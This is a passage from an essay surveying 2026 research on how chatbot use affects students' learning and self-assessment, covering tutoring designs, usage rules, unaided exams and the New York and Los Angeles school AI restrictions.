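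Some participants instead earned 10 points for a correct answer they reached alone or with general guidance, and only 1 point if they asked the chatbot for the complete answer. They used the chatbot less but did no better on the test. Payment had more effect in the experiments with film questions, but participants there earned money for accuracy, whereas these points had no cash value.

### Tools that question or comment

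A chatbot that asks questions should help students notice what they don't know, because they have to find the answers themselves, but the results so far are disappointing. GPT Tutor's hints protected Turkish students' learning, but the students still overestimated their exam performance. In a trial by Thoeni and Fryer with 450 university students, described in the Microsoft review, a tutor that used Socratic questioning had no significant effect on test scores or on students' confidence in their ability. The expert review of Writor, which comments on drafts without supplying text, didn't cover how students judge themselves after using it.

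*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) describes a stricter design for two graduate courses in research methods. Students had to state and justify a position before the AI would respond, which left a record of what each student thought before she had help. The researchers measured critical thinking disposition and metacognitive awareness before and after the semester, but neither measure would show whether a student could predict her own results.

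Teachers can also give students rules for using a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) divided statistics students at the University of Tehran into three groups: one had no chatbot, one could use a chatbot freely, and one had the same chatbot with training and rules. The rules told students to ask for reasoning before answers, request one step at a time and check what the chatbot told them. Students given the rules followed an average of 3.2 of the six kinds of rule, while students who used the chatbot freely followed 2.4 without being told to.

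Amanlou and colleagues report that the guided students did better on unaided quizzes and judged their understanding more accurately, but they call the evidence preliminary. Only 37 students remained in the analysis. The researchers also regrouped four students according to how they had actually used the chatbot, so the comparison partly reflects differences between students who follow rules and those who don't. They measured calibration by multiplying students' ratings of their understanding by ten and subtracting their test scores, but a student who rates her understanding at 7 out of 10 isn't necessarily predicting a mark of 70.

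### Explaining the answer back

Students who have to explain an answer in their own words soon find out whether they understood it. In the experiment with prepared ChatGPT texts, just trying to write an explanation made students less confident in their ability to explain the answers. This is some of the best evidence for any of these measures because it concerns self-assessment directly.

Teachers rarely have time to question every student, but software could do it. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a course with 11 students in which a chatbot interviewed them on topics such as the Turing test. The typical interview lasted 19 to 30 minutes, depending on the assignment. For the final exam, students used locked-down computers under supervision so they couldn't pass the questions to another AI. The pilot suggests that such interviews are practical, but 11 students are too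 few to show whether they improve self-judgement.

### Explanations that reveal a disagreement

An AI can also show a person where her reasoning differs from its own. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made predictions and could hand any of them to an AI. Some of the experts first saw explanations of how the AI reached its predictions. Their confidence then matched their performance more closely, and they made better decisions about when to hand a prediction to the AI.

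This happened only when the explanations showed that the AI's reasoning differed from the expert's. The disagreement made people less confident, which corrected overconfidence but could also lower the confidence of people who were doing well. Similarly, a history student who explains why kings needed parliament's consent, and then sees where a chatbot's account differs, might discover a gap in her knowledge or abandon a good argument. The method works best if she can find out afterwards which account was right.

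### Records of who wrote what

People who had put a chatbot's ideas into their own words claimed most of those ideas as their own a week later. A record of who contributed what would let a history student check in June what she has forgotten since October. Liu and colleagues, who built Writor, cite research in which tracking where text came from helped restore writers' sense of agency.

*AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a master's course in which 16 students had to tag every piece of code that came from AI, stay within a budget of 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session, and write a short reflection at the end. Because these rules applied together, comparing this group with the 17 students who used AI freely can't show what the tags achieved. The tags were also meant mainly to keep the teaching team informed.

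Nobody seems to have tested whether such records keep people's opinion of their unaided ability accurate. They could help only partly. Knowing that a chatbot supplied most of an essay should stop a student from treating it as evidence of her talent, but she still wouldn't know how well she would have written it herself.

### Which students disengage most

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely. Routine users reported less reflection on their own understanding, less critical thinking and less need to know why things work. The link was strongest for reflection: AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with reflection 0.66 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.41 for critical thinking and 0.21 for the need to know why.

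The students most prone to this pattern enjoyed technology for its own sake, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers. Universities usually regard these traits as strengths. Students who had more experience with AI, or were further into their degrees, were no less prone to it.

A survey cannot show that AI caused any of this, because students who already reflected little may have taken to chatbots more readily. Choudhuri and colleagues say that they report associations rather than causes. The results also depend on students' descriptions of their own habits. Heavy users who say they seldom stop to check their understanding are admitting a weakness, which one wouldn't expect from people with an inflated view of their own thinking.

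Confidence with computers is different from confidence in a subject. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning to write proofs used AI more if they doubted their own ability, and those who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. Maier and colleagues also found that people who were less sure of their fractions asked for more complete answers. The students most at risk of learning little may therefore be those who are comfortable with the tool but unsure of the material, though they also have less of a false sense of mastery to correct.

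### Whether people would choose these habits

Critics reply that the measures depend on someone imposing them, and that most users left to themselves will choose the easiest option. After several months of using AI, few of the Chinese students still spent as long on their homework. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), most of the students who had to request AI feedback themselves never did. They were passing up comments on their work, which suggests that even a useful habit needs prompting. Outsourcing can also become a habit. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people without the notes who had asked for one complete answer asked for the next one too 70 percent of the time. The notes reduced this only to 56 percent.

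Defenders of the third position can cite the same experiment in reply. Among people who had the chatbot without notes or altered rewards, only 39 percent ever asked for a complete answer. However, the chatbot offered guidance unless people explicitly requested more, and participants knew they would later be tested without AI. Either fact could have discouraged outsourcing. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a research assistant judged that 46 of the 73 students who used ChatGPT did so to support their own work, although a language model put only 38 in that group. These students also worked in a supervised session followed by a test.

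People can therefore avoid the easy route, but the critics are right that their surroundings matter more than their good intentions, and teachers can change those surroundings. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI activities designed by instructors improved learning. Students may not ask for limits. Of the 1,157 who said what they disliked about the AI aids or how to improve them, 4 percent raised overreliance and 9 percent wanted less AI or the choice not to use it.

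### The case for exams without AI

An exam without AI gives the history student a mark for what she can write alone, whether or not she would have chosen to test herself. It also gives her a reason to practise during the year. If, before the exam, she wrote down the mark she expected, she would see how far off her estimate was.

Short unaided essays every few weeks would serve a student better than a single exam in June, which would correct her opinion of herself only after a year in which she could have improved. Yet monthly closed-book exams didn't stop the Chinese students' marks from falling. Exams may keep people's beliefs accurate without changing how they study.

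Exams also leave out much of what historians do. A two-hour exam without sources can test whether a student can construct an argument, but not whether she can find evidence in an archive. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest alternating assisted and unaided work. Students might write a program with AI, then repair and adapt it without AI in a supervised lab. The history student could similarly defend or revise her chatbot-assisted essay in a supervised hour.

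In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), a teacher describes asking students to help set the rules for AI in their course. The students themselves proposed proctored exams for assessment. The teacher calls this answer honest but is not yet willing to adopt it fully.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

On September 2, 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned generative AI tools for one school year for students up to eighth grade, when they are about 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026). Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

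Both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release but were moving towards allowing it within months. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that parents and teachers campaigned for the new restrictions and would probably resist another reversal. Their concerns go beyond learning. One teacher wanted New York's ban to include high schools because teenagers use chatbots as free therapy.

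The case for banning AI is strongest for young children, who have the fewest skills to fall back on. A ten-year-old who has never written a paragraph alone can't know which skills she lacks or design her own unaided tests. If she does her schoolwork without AI, every piece shows her and her teacher what she can do. Older students have more to gain from learning to work with AI while they still have teachers to check the results.

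But a ban on district devices doesn't cover phones at home, and the Chinese students' losses were linked to homework. Teachers who assume the ban is working might even trust homework marks too much. Rotter and colleagues cite a warning that complete bans could increase unreflective use. It is too early to know how either policy has affected students' skills or their opinions of themselves.

New York also plans AI literacy classes twice a year for all high school students, and supervised trials of a few AI tools for some of them, according to ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). The classes alone may not be enough, since in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, students with more AI experience were no more reflective when they used it. The supervised trials could do more if students also had to do the same kind of work without the tools and compare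 the results.
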